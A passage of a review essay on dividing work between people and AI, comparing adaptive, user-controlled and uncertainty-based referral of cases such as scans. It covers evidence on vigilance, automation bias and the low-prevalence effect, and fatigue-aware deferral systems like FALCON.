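Berretta and colleagues ran the most recent direct comparison, in which people assembled gearboxes with a robot arm. The robot held gears and placed parts while the person inserted shafts and bearings and tightened nuts. Each person built one gearbox by hand and then four with the robot, and the visit took about an hour.

In the adaptive group, the robot changed speed according to its distance from the person. A camera tracked the person's head and hands, and a computer recalculated their shortest distance to the robot every 200 milliseconds. The robot ran at full speed beyond 75 centimetres, slowed steadily as the person came closer, and stopped at 25 centimetres. In the adaptable group, people used buttons to choose among three speeds. In the static group, the robot always ran at 65 percent of its maximum speed.

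| Measure | Adaptive (6 people) | Adaptable (11 people) | Static (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption in the task, or "flow" (1–11) | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Task demands (1–7) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Autonomy in decisions (1–5) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fit of the workplace to the person (1–6) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Average robot cycle (seconds) | 320 | 381 | 446 |

The four questionnaire measures did not clearly differ between the adaptive and adaptable groups, but each group differed significantly from the static group on some of them. The adaptive group felt more absorbed and found that the work suited them better than the static group did. The adaptable group felt more autonomous and reported higher demands than the static group.

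Cycle times did differ between the robots, but we can learn little about the people from them. The adaptive robot sped up by itself whenever someone moved away, while the adaptable one ran at 65 percent speed unless the person pressed a button. People changed its speed only about once on average. The static robot couldn't go any faster, so its longer cycle times were a result of its design.

Higher demands weren't necessarily a drawback either, because all three averages fell well on the low side of a scale that ran from "too low" through "exactly right" to "too high". In work this easy, deciding on the robot's speed may have added some welcome involvement. The opposite was true of the students in Bailey and colleagues' study, who already had three tasks to do.

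The adaptive group is too small to support firm conclusions, and Berretta and colleagues call their study exploratory. They also excluded four people who had misjudged whether the robot's speed was fixed, automatic or under their control. If most of them came from the adaptive group, as its small size suggests, the people left in that group were the ones who had noticed the robot responding to them. Someone who understood the rule could control the speed by stepping back, so the adaptive condition could work partly like an adaptable one. The study did not measure vigilance, and absorption in an assembly task is not a substitute, because a person absorbed in one task can miss what happens in another.

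### Calhoun's argument and the replies to it

Calhoun, who had helped run the drone experiments with adaptive automation, argued in 2022 that designers should prioritise adaptable automation. According to Berretta and colleagues, this argument rests on concerns about transparency, trust and accountability as machines become more autonomous. Automatic changes can irritate people, reduce acceptance and weaken situation awareness if users can't predict them or see a reason for them. Calhoun therefore wants researchers to spend less effort on building the ideal adaptive system and more on testing user control with efficient interfaces.

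One argument for adaptive automation is that it spares people the effort of deciding who does what. An adaptive system can relieve an overloaded person without waiting for a request, and it doesn't interrupt the work with repeated questions about the allocation. Bailey and colleagues also expected it to match the demands of the task more closely to the person's state. Berretta and colleagues reversed Calhoun's title for their own paper, but they conclude that their findings do not consistently favour either scheme.

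The experiments favour different systems on situation awareness because they measured different kinds of it. Bailey and colleagues' published result favours the adaptive system for knowing gauge settings, while Montgomery's favours user control for knowing whether a task is assigned to the person or the machine. The second kind is closer to Calhoun's concern about unpredictable changes. It also matters more to someone reading scans, who needs to know which ones the AI has already decided, but a clear worklist could show that without giving the reader any control.

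The claim about trust has less support in the direct comparisons. In Berretta and colleagues' study, trust in the robot rose with experience and did not differ significantly between the groups. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments since 2000, suggests that the trigger affects trust, which developed better when changes in allocation followed events or the person's state, and when people could see why the changes happened and quickly override them. It also warns that performance-based switching can erode trust if it is opaque or badly timed. These findings support Calhoun's objection to some adaptive systems, but they also indicate how to build one that avoids it.

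A clinic might reasonably want a named person to be accountable for deciding when an AI may clear scans alone, even if an automatic rule were slightly more accurate. None of the experiments tested accountability, and better detection scores couldn't settle how much it should matter.

Calhoun's emphasis on interfaces is a good reply to the evidence on workload, because a button that works for ten seconds at a time is a poor test of what user control could achieve. Ruff and Calhoun report that operators could usually draw a drone's next manoeuvre in less than a minute, and estimate that this took 90 percent less attention than flying the same path by hand. Nineteen drone operators also judged a system with several levels of delegation promising. But the estimate compares drawing with manual flying, and the nineteen operators were rating a demonstration, so neither result shows that a better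 interface would close the gap with adaptive automation.

More choice doesn't always help, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much an automated system explained to them, and these people used the automation no more accurately than people given a fixed amount of explanation. People who choose their own tasks may also keep the wrong ones. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, bases a design guideline on pilots' inclination to do the easier or more rewarding tasks themselves, whereas referral by uncertainty would give people the opposite mix.

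The experiments by Bailey and colleagues support the workload argument for adaptive systems, but the four-hour experiment doesn't, because the performance-based system was the most tiring. In Johnson's meta-analysis, adaptive automation reliably lowered workload across studies, but that doesn't show it is better than user control. Lower workload helps attention only when people have too much to do, so the small effort of managing the AI might be useful for a reader who waits a long time between referrals.

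Overall, user control is modestly better at keeping people actively involved, and adaptive control often reduces their effort. The evidence for greater involvement is slightly better change detection, more active management and fewer mode errors, none of which measures vigilance over hours. On this evidence, I would not choose either scheme for its effect on vigilance.

### The missing comparison

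No published experiment seems to have compared uncertainty-based with adaptable allocation over a long watch. Fügener and colleagues came closest with their photograph experiments, but they reported only overall accuracy.

The direct comparisons that do exist differ too much in task and trigger to average. In the table, "user control" means adaptable allocation.

| Comparison | Adaptive trigger | Participants and time | Detection or performance | Workload and experience | Main weakness |
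|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | Performance | 17 and 18 students in two experiments, periods under 10 minutes | Fewer gauge readings caught with user control, but also fewer mode errors | Less use of automation with user control | Points rewarded manual work |
| Bailey and colleagues | Brain signals | 36 analysed in each of two experiments, three 15-minute trials | Failure detection 86.6% adaptive, 88.8% with user control; not significantly different | Workload 58.6 adaptive, 73.5 with user control | Schemes tested in separate experiments |
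| Swiss process-control experiment | Events or performance | 36 people, four hours | No clear difference | More active management with user control; more fatigue and anxiety with the performance trigger | Small groups |
| Kidwell and colleagues, described by Ruff and Calhoun | Performance | Same people tried both schemes | Slightly better change detection but slower image analysis with user control | Managing the automation took effort | No yoked condition |
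| Berretta and colleagues | Distance from the robot | 27 people, about an hour | Faster robot cycles with the adaptive scheme | No clear difference between the two schemes | Six people in the adaptive group; no measure of vigilance |

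## How would referral by uncertainty affect attention?

Without a direct test, the best way to predict how referral affects attention is to identify how it changes the reader's task and compare each change with experiments on similar tasks.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It refers the 200 it is least certain about, which contain 40 of the errors. Errors then make up 20 percent of the referred cases but only 1.25 percent of the 800 it keeps, compared with 5 percent overall. Suppose also that the reader can see the AI's answer to every case and has to report the wrong ones.

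We can measure the strength of the reader's evidence by how many times likelier the visible features would be if the AI were wrong than if it were right. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds of an error, p / (1 − p), where p is the error rate, to give the updated odds. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the reader should report an error when the updated odds exceed 1, which happens when the ratio exceeds (1 − p) / p. This threshold is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for all the cases together, 4 for the referred cases and 79 for the retained ones. A shadow that appears ten times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right would therefore justify overruling the AI on a referred scan but not on a retained one.

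The last two columns of the table are for an ideal reader who knows these error rates and has a constant sensitivity (d′) of 2. The best criterion for this reader is c = ln(ratio) / d′.

| Cases checked | AI errors | Error rate | Ratio needed | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, without referral | 50 | 5% | 19 | 16 | 6 |
| 200 referred | 40 | 20% | 4 | 25 | 7 |
| 800 retained | 10 | 1.25% | 79 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

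Referral raises the number of errors caught from 16 to 26, because the reader can act on weaker evidence where errors are common. But the ideal reader finds only one of the ten retained errors, down from about three without referral, even though this reader's attention never lapses. Missing nearly all the retained errors therefore doesn't by itself show that a real reader has stopped paying attention.

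If missing an error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratios fall by a factor of 20, to about 1, 0.2 and 4. The reader should then treat the retained cases much as a reader who considers both mistakes equally bad would treat the referred ones. The reader's sensitivity may also be lower on the referred cases, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people. If both mistakes are equally bad and d′ is 1 on the referred cases, the reader would catch seven or eight of the 40 errors instead of 25. With the same d′ but no referral, the reader would catch fewer than one of them.

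### Why the referred cases may hold attention

Referral could help people stay attentive by removing the dull part of the job. At two cases a minute, a reader who checks everything meets an AI error about every ten minutes, while a reader who sees only referred cases meets one about every two and a half minutes. Each referred case also needs a real decision, because the AI doesn't have a good answer. If people lose control of their attention when work seems pointless, cases where effort is often useful should help them keep it.

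Some of the evidence already discussed fits this. In Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' study, mammogram readers found cancers at a steady rate over 200 women in a row, as many cases as the AI refers here. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who received delegated photographs were more satisfied than those who received random ones. Neither result is conclusive, because most of the mammograms were ordinary and the delegated photographs were ones that people tend to get right.

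Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *Too Much of the Same*. They analysed data from 226 people, recruited online, who classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A learning-to-defer system had handed over all the images. Accuracy did not change across the three blocks of 50. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the number of images to avoid tiring people. They had also removed poor images and those on which earlier volunteers disagreed most, so the set was probably easier than what an AI would really refer. The 15 best performers also earned a bonus, an incentive that a clinic's readers don't have.

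AI errors can also be common among referred exams without cancer being common. In decision referral, the radiologist looks for cancer without seeing an AI answer, and Leibig and colleagues expected cancer to be no more common among the referred exams. In that case, the drop from 19 to 4 doesn't apply.

Referred cases may also be less varied than optimists assume. Pesenti and colleagues tested three referral methods and found that each tended to pick the class that was rare in the AI's training data. With chest X-rays, the systems referred 10 percent of all images but 38 to 48 percent of those in the rarer class. When the researchers removed most images of one class of galaxy from the training data, that class's share of the referred images rose from about half to about 90 percent with two methods and to 67 percent with the third.

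Their experiment with people showed that such a lopsided set can cause mistakes. People correctly classified 72 percent of smooth galaxies when half of their images were smooth, 62 percent when nine in ten were, and 79 percent when one in ten was. Pesenti and colleagues suspect a habit known from multiple-choice exams, in which students distrust a long run of the same answer and change a correct one to break it. In the lopsided conditions, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong, though this analysis was exploratory. Fading attention fits the results less naturally, because it would be expected to harm detection of the rare class. A reader who gets 30 doubtful but healthy scans in a row might start recalling women for reasons similar to those the researchers suspect.

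### Rare errors among the retained cases

The concern is about the other 800 cases. A reader who checks two a minute meets an error every 40 minutes on average, with no warning of which case contains it. Psychologists call the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. One in a hundred is close to the 1.25 percent of cases that contain errors in the example.

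*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers set a more cautious criterion, by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and security officers, did not differ detectably from novices. The shift in criterion grew with the gap in prevalence between the conditions, as expected from the calculation for the ideal reader.

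The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that met their criteria. Most of the rare-target conditions had target rates of 2 to 5 percent, so there is less evidence for a rate of 1.25 percent or for the 20 percent rate among referred cases.

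The shift was about one standard deviation greater when people got feedback after every image on whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was there, which teaches people to expect none. Scan readers seldom find out the same day whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for a clinic. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification tasks without feedback in which people did the opposite and widened the rare category to include more cases. That looks much like what happened with the galaxies, where people had no feedback and gave too many images the rarer label.

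Unlike the vigilance decrement, the low prevalence effect doesn't need time to develop. People are more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare, and a long watch may make them more so. In ordinary searches, they miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. But someone monitoring a continuously changing display can't finish one image early and move on. For that kind of search, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, attribute the misses to how strongly an item must stand out before people respond to it. Control-room staff could therefore miss rare errors even if they never looked away.

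A second reader may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which combining several people's judgements of the same cases usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But in one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10 percent of the cases contained one, and adding people did not reduce the misses. If most people miss a target, a majority vote misses it too. The ideal reader in the example misses nearly nine in ten of the retained errors, so a clinic would have to act on a single reader's suspicion rather than on a vote.

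Reading the referred cases may not keep the reader in practice for spotting errors in the cases the AI keeps. The referred cases contain plenty of errors, but probably of a different kind, since the AI recognised that those cases were doubtful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for two rare letters and inserted extra trials with known targets. The extra trials helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. If scans work the same way, practice at judging faint shadows will not necessarily make a reader better at noticing a tumour that the AI has mistaken for ordinary tissue.

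### Silence as a sign of safety

In the example, the AI's uncertainty flags 40 of the 50 errors but not the other ten. Readers may assume that a case without a flag is safe and look at it less carefully, or not at all.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tested how people monitor a system with the help of alarms of different quality. Sixty-five engineering students spent half an hour in a flight simulation, where they steered, managed fuel and watched four gauges, which malfunctioned 16 times in every ten minutes. For four of the five groups, a red light signalled most of the malfunctions, and the students had to find the others themselves. The last column assumes that the students responded to every alarm.

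| Alarm reliability (%) | Malfunctions without an alarm, per 10 minutes | Share of those that students caught (%) | Malfunctions that both missed, per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75 | 5 | 75 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 4 | 71 | 1.2 |
| 87.5 | 2 | 58 | 0.8 |
| 93.75 | 1 | 51 | 0.5 |

Students caught a smaller share of an alarm's misses when the alarm was more reliable, though with 13 students in each group the differences were not statistically significant. The eye-tracking results are clearer, and show that students with the two most reliable alarms spent less of their time looking at the gauges and more of it on steering. On average, they judged these alarms to be 80 and 87 percent reliable. Both estimates were too low, so overrating the alarms doesn't explain the shift in attention.

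Even so, the student and the alarm together missed fewer malfunctions when the alarm was good. A clinic could likewise accept that readers catch a smaller share of the retained errors if the AI leaves few enough of them. But the comparison makes referral look better in one way, because a stray pointer is much easier to see than a subtle tumour, and students encountered many more malfunctions than a reader would encounter errors.

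The student's alarm also never went off without reason, whereas the AI in the example would have been right on 160 of the 200 cases it refers. That is reasonable for a rule that refers uncertain cases, but if the reader sees the AI's answers, they will agree with four in five of them. This could lead to the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic described.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on why people stop checking automated work. When a manual task and an automated one compete for attention, people favour the manual one. Two teams tried to prevent this by putting the automated task in the centre of the screen, but neither succeeded, so the cause seems to be where people direct their attention and not simply where they look. Under referral, the doubtful cases are the manual task, so they may draw attention away from the cases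 the model handles.

Merritt and colleagues add that such neglect can be rational when the automation is reliable. In the example, an ideal reader who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would spend nearly seven hours on the 800 retained scans and catch about one error. With an error rate of 1.25 percent, skipping these scans to spend longer on the referred cases may be a good use of time, unless missing an error would be very harmful.

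How the system presents images it doesn't flag also matters. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, ran four experiments in which a total of 152 students searched mammograms for an artificially inserted cancer, which was present in one image in ten. A simulated AI flagged two thirds of the cancers with a written message. Images without a flag carried no message in two experiments and an explicit all-clear, such as "Cancer Absent", in the other two. People relied too much on the AI in all four, but they missed fewer cancers when it gave a definite warning and otherwise displayed nothing. A missing flag therefore misleads people, and an explicit all-clear seems to mislead them more. The "normal" label in PRAIM, the German screening study, is an all-clear of this kind, although trained radiologists may treat it more sceptically than students would.

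### Telling people that the AI deferred

Simulations of referral usually assume that people judge a referred case exactly as they would without an AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their 198 participants decided whether each photograph contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers had selected them so that the AI's answer was right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of information.

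People were right 58.4 percent of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9 percent when they also saw a message that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. The result supports the idea that referral can draw attention to where it is needed, but the researchers didn't measure concentration or response times. The whole session took 20 to 30 minutes, and nobody knows whether the message would still have the same effect after 200 repetitions.

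Showing people the AI's own answer, by contrast, lowered their accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent, averaged over photographs with and without the deferral message. A correct answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Wrong answers had the larger effect because people and the AI struggled with the same photographs. Without seeing the AI's answers, people were right on 66 percent of the photographs it classified correctly and 51 percent of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. They were also more easily swayed when they felt unsure. A clinic that refers scans should therefore probably hide the AI's answer, at least until the reader has formed an opinion.

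Clinicians reacted less well to a similar message. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI separately scored three possible causes, which can occur together: pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. For half of the clinicians, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the scores that were probably wrong.

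| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions (%) | Needed treatments missed (%) | Unneeded treatments given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| Wrong AI scores | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| Message that the AI deferred | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Hiding the wrong scores removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. They apparently took the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not suspect the condition. They also rated the cases as slightly harder. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 for the others. Experience may teach people what the message means, but the experienced group also contained more doctors and older people.

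The two studies differ in what else people could see. In the Serengeti task, the AI either gave its whole answer or withheld it, whereas clinicians in the hospital task saw some of a patient's scores but not others, so the visible scores could dominate their thinking. Hemmer and colleagues, whose participants saw no AI answers, found that telling people about the delegation made no measurable difference. Referring a whole case without showing an AI answer seems safe and might help a little, but showing only some of the AI's output for a case is risky.

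### Hard runs and quiet stretches

Referral also changes the timing of the work, depending on how cases arrive. If the AI sorts a day's scans in advance, the person reads the 200 referred ones one after another, and the main danger is tiredness. In a control room, cases arrive one at a time. Suppose one arrives every minute and the AI refers one in five at random. The average wait between referrals is five minutes, but over the 1,000 decisions about seven waits will last longer than 15 minutes. If a better AI refers only 50 cases, the average wait grows to 20 minutes, so improving the AI makes the boredom worse. Hard cases that arrive in clusters would lengthen the quiet stretches further.

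The evidence that a run of hard cases tires people is indirect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods and rate their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When students rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a conflict that the automation later missed were 1.75 times lower. The odds were 1.4 times lower when they rated their fatigue one point above their average. If 200 doubtful cases in a row are more tiring than a normal mixture, readers may become worse at catching the retained errors as well. However, the same team's earlier experiment found no effect of workload, and ratings can't show what caused the misses.

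The best evidence on quiet stretches is still the study by Ficarella and colleagues, in which people responded more slowly after gaps of up to a minute and a half. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) examined whether reliable automation makes people's minds wander. Sixteen volunteers supervised an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side 5 times out of 67 in one session of about 50 minutes, and 27 times in another. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

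Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last. They were no more common in the reliable session, even though people trusted the autopilot more in that session (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9). Time on the task seems to matter more than reliability or trust, which counts against the idea that reliable automation makes people's minds wander by increasing their trust.

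With only 16 people, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect of reliability. The task also kept everyone equally busy, since an obstacle appeared every 45 seconds or so and people had to acknowledge each manoeuvre. When the autopilot chose badly, an orange circle appeared around the obstacle ahead. People caught about nine in ten of its errors in both sessions, but that rate may not hold for errors without a warning. The result suggests that cutting the error rate from 5 to 1.25 percent would not by itself make a reader's mind wander. The study did not test what happens when referral also takes away most of the reader's work.

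### Recovery when the automation fails

Researchers say automation has a higher degree when it does more of a task and extends from gathering information to carrying out decisions. A meta-analysis that Griffiths and colleagues cite found that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but tends to weaken people's awareness of the situation and their performance after the automation fails.

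Griffiths and colleagues' own experiment supports part of this. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the others, it changed an aircraft's altitude without the student's approval. It missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students whose automation changed altitudes took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups resolved a similar share of them. The students who only had highlighting raised more false alarms.

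Uncertainty-based referral fully automates the cases the AI keeps and automates very little of the work on the cases it refers. A 12-second delay in recovery could be disastrous in a car or a control tower, but it makes no difference to a woman whose cancer the reader still finds. For a clinic, it matters more that students caught about as many failures in both groups, although six failures per person give only a rough measure. A harder test would be a breakdown that returned all 1,000 scans to a reader who had seen only the doubtful 200 for months. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how well that reader would cope.

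### The same questions when the user chooses

With adaptable allocation, the error rates depend on how well the person chooses which cases to keep. Suppose the reader keeps 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these include 20 of the AI's 50 errors, instead of the 40 they would include under referral. Errors then make up 10 percent of the kept cases and 3.75 percent of those left to the AI, so the required ratios are 9 and about 26. An ideal reader with a d′ of 2 who checked everything would catch about 17 errors, compared with 26 under referral. Errors would be more common among the cases left to the AI, which makes each one a little easier to catch, but there would be 30 of them instead of 10. The figure of 20 is invented, but Fügener and colleagues' participants chose so poorly on the harder photographs that a reader's own choices seem likely to do worse than referral wherever the AI is well calibrated.

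User control gives readers less reason to take the AI's silence as a sign that a scan is safe. A reader who passes a scan to the AI because it looks difficult already knows the case is doubtful. This fits Montgomery's finding of fewer mode errors under user control. Readers also have no quiet stretches, because they decide who handles each scan.

However, choosing takes effort, as Bailey and colleagues' button experiment showed, and in Griffiths and colleagues' study people caught fewer failures when their workload was higher. Choosing might therefore use up some of the attention it is supposed to protect. It is more likely to help someone with too little to do than a reader with a full queue.

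People can also choose to stop watching. A reader who switches the AI on for the whole afternoon has chosen the highest degree of automation, with the same risk of poor recovery as if a designer had imposed it. Le Blanc and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their simulated plant. Since people rarely change the level of automation once they have chosen it, their choice may still apply hours later.

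A reader whose mind has wandered may also feel that everything is under control and see no reason to take any scans back from the AI. Gouraud and colleagues' volunteers rated the task as less demanding when their minds had wandered than when they were focused. The researchers warn that people in this state could leave work with the automation despite its earlier errors, or take on work they don't have the capacity to do. Under uncertainty-based allocation, the AI would still send the reader the next doubtful scan, although the wait could be long.

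## Can the allocation rule be designed to protect attention?

Uncertainty-based referral sends a reader the same scans whether the reader is fresh or tired. Some researchers have tried to correct this with rules that estimate the reader's current accuracy. Other designs add work purely to keep people attentive, or let the person set limits within which the system assigns cases. The mathematics is well developed, but few tests have involved real people, and fewer have lasted long enough for attention to fade.

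### How a tired reader changes the threshold

In the five-scan example of Chow's rule, the reader was right on 85 percent of cases and each review counted as 0.05 of an error, so the AI referred every scan with confidence below 0.80. Suppose the reader tires and is right on 70 percent. Referring a scan then counts as 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 of an error, so the AI should refer only scans with confidence below 0.65.

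| AI confidence | AI's chance of error | Fresh reader (threshold 0.80) | Tired reader (threshold 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Retain | Retain |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Retain | Retain |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Retain | Retain |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Refer | Retain |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Refer | Refer |
| Expected errors, all five scans | | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Expected errors, retained scans only | | 0.16 | 0.46 |

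The reader now gets one scan instead of two. With these figures, moving the threshold saves a review but prevents no errors, because the AI and the tired reader are equally likely to get the fourth scan wrong. The expected number of errors among the scans the AI keeps also nearly triples. If the reader is also responsible for those scans, they have more unmarked errors to catch when they are least able to catch them.

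This calculation also leaves out the effect of a referral on later cases. Suppose each referral tires the reader enough to lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on the next 50 referred scans. Each referral then adds 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 expected errors, which lowers the threshold for a fresh reader from 0.80 to 0.75. The actual number of added errors depends on which scans the AI will refer later, so a rule that considers one case at a time can't calculate it.

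### FALCON

Zhang and colleagues designed a system, FALCON, that accounts for this later effect. It works through a session of 100 or 200 cases in order and counts how many it has referred to the person.

In the model behind FALCON, the person's accuracy depends only on how many cases have been referred to them. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. If we apply one of the published example curves to a session of 200 cases, the person starts at 90 percent and reaches 100 percent after ten referred cases. Accuracy is still about 98 percent after 50, but it falls to 85 percent after 75 and 72 percent after 100.

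FALCON uses the image and the count to assign each case to the AI or the person. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Over many simulated sessions, it earns a point for every correct final answer and adjusts its choices to earn more points over a whole session. It can therefore learn to save the person's best period for the cases where a person helps most.

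The designers also set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases the person handles. When FALCON refers too many, training adds a penalty for referrals and raises it until the share falls below the upper limit. A similar penalty applies when it refers too few. With limits of 55 and 65 percent, for example, the AI handles about 40 percent of cases.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods of learning to defer on a large collection of everyday photographs. The scores below show each method's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, after it was trained on the same fatigue pattern it was tested on.

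| How the person's accuracy changed | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed above 80 percent | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Rose, then fell gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Fell from above 90 to below 50 percent within 80 steps | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON's advantage was less than one point when the person hardly tired and five points when the person tired quickly. On four image datasets with a wide range of fatigue curves, FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

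All the people in these experiments were simulated. A computer drew right and wrong answers with the probability given by the curve, regardless of how hard the image was. The results show that a rule can make good use of a known decline in accuracy, but not that real people's accuracy declines in this way.

Zhang and colleagues borrowed one curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose correct recall rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings, but they used it to simulate someone classifying images of colon tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' much larger study of screening found no fall in cancer detection as readers assessed 200 women in a row. If FALCON used the 1997 curve for such readers, it would take cases away while the readers could still judge those cases well.

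### Does only referred work tire people?

FALCON's count assumes that cases the AI handles place no load on the person, an assumption Zhang and colleagues call selective fatigue. This is reasonable if a reader never sees the scans the AI handles and can rest or do something else, but much less plausible if the reader has to watch the AI's decisions.

Several findings on driving suggest that watching is tiring in itself. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) describe research in which people found partial automation, which they had to supervise continuously, more exhausting than manual driving or a higher level of automation. Another team analysed the driver's tasks step by step and concluded that monitoring the automation would add to mental load. Gouraud and colleagues' volunteers, who mostly watched an autopilot,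 also reported more and more unrelated thoughts over 50 minutes.

Suppose the AI keeps 60 scans in a row while the reader watches its decisions for half an hour. FALCON's referral count doesn't change, so its estimate of the reader's fatigue is no higher when the next doubtful scan is referred. A simple fix would be to add a fraction of a referral to the count for each scan the AI keeps. If watching were a third as tiring as judging, those 60 scans would count as 20 referrals. But someone would have to measure that fraction, and it probably depends on how closely the reader is watching.

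The count also never falls during a session, because Zhang and colleagues left out short-term recovery to keep the model simple. In the model, a reader would therefore be as tired after an hour's lunch as before it.

FALCON responds to declining accuracy only by sending the person less work. This is sensible if the person has done too much, but if attention is falling because too little is happening, fewer referrals would make the quiet stretches longer. In the letter search by Freeman and colleagues, performance declined only among people whose task became less demanding when their engagement fell.

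The lower limit on referrals offers some protection against underload, but it applies to the whole session. A system could meet it by referring 60 cases in the first hour and almost none in the second. To protect attention, a designer would also need to cap the time between referrals.

### Following the person's recent results

Mou and colleagues' system learns from sequences of cases how a person's accuracy usually changes, so it doesn't have to assume a particular fatigue curve. It also uses feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right. This feedback is available only for referred cases, since the person doesn't answer the others.

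They tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late on, team accuracy was 93.7 percent, compared with 90.4 percent under ordinary learning to defer. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 points. They then replayed 200 real answers from each annotator and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the smallest of which could be due to chance. The replay is better evidence than a test with purely simulated people, but no AI was choosing the annotators' cases when they gave those answers.

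Most of the gain came from knowing when in a session the person tended to get worse. Without any feedback about the person's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern. A clinic might get much of the benefit from a good record of how accuracy changes over a shift, provided the pattern is stable. But the studies of mammogram readers conflict even on whether false recalls rise or fall as the hours pass.

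Feedback on individual answers is scarce in screening, where it can take years to learn whether a woman who was cleared had cancer. A system that has nearly stopped referring cases to someone also gets no new answers from them, so it can't detect that the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional referrals to check for recovery. They warn that human oversight shrinks when the AI takes over cases from someone it rates as unreliable, which is dangerous if the AI is wrong. Employers could also use the record of correct answers to monitor individual workers, so Mou and colleagues want it used only to decide referrals.

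### Referral that depends on task load

People can also make more errors because they have too many cases to finish in the time available. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) addresses this problem for cases that arrive in batches. The AI examines the whole batch and calculates a referral index for every case at each possible number of referrals. The index is the AI's expected cost minus the person's expected cost at that workload, which includes the cost of the review. For each number of referrals, the AI selects that many cases with the highest indices and adds up their indices. It then chooses the number with the largest total.

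To illustrate the procedure with the five scans, suppose the reader's chance of error is 0.10 with one scan to judge, 0.15 with two and 0.25 with three, and the penalty for a review is still 0.05.

| Scans referred | Reader's chance of error | Referral index of each scan | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.35 |
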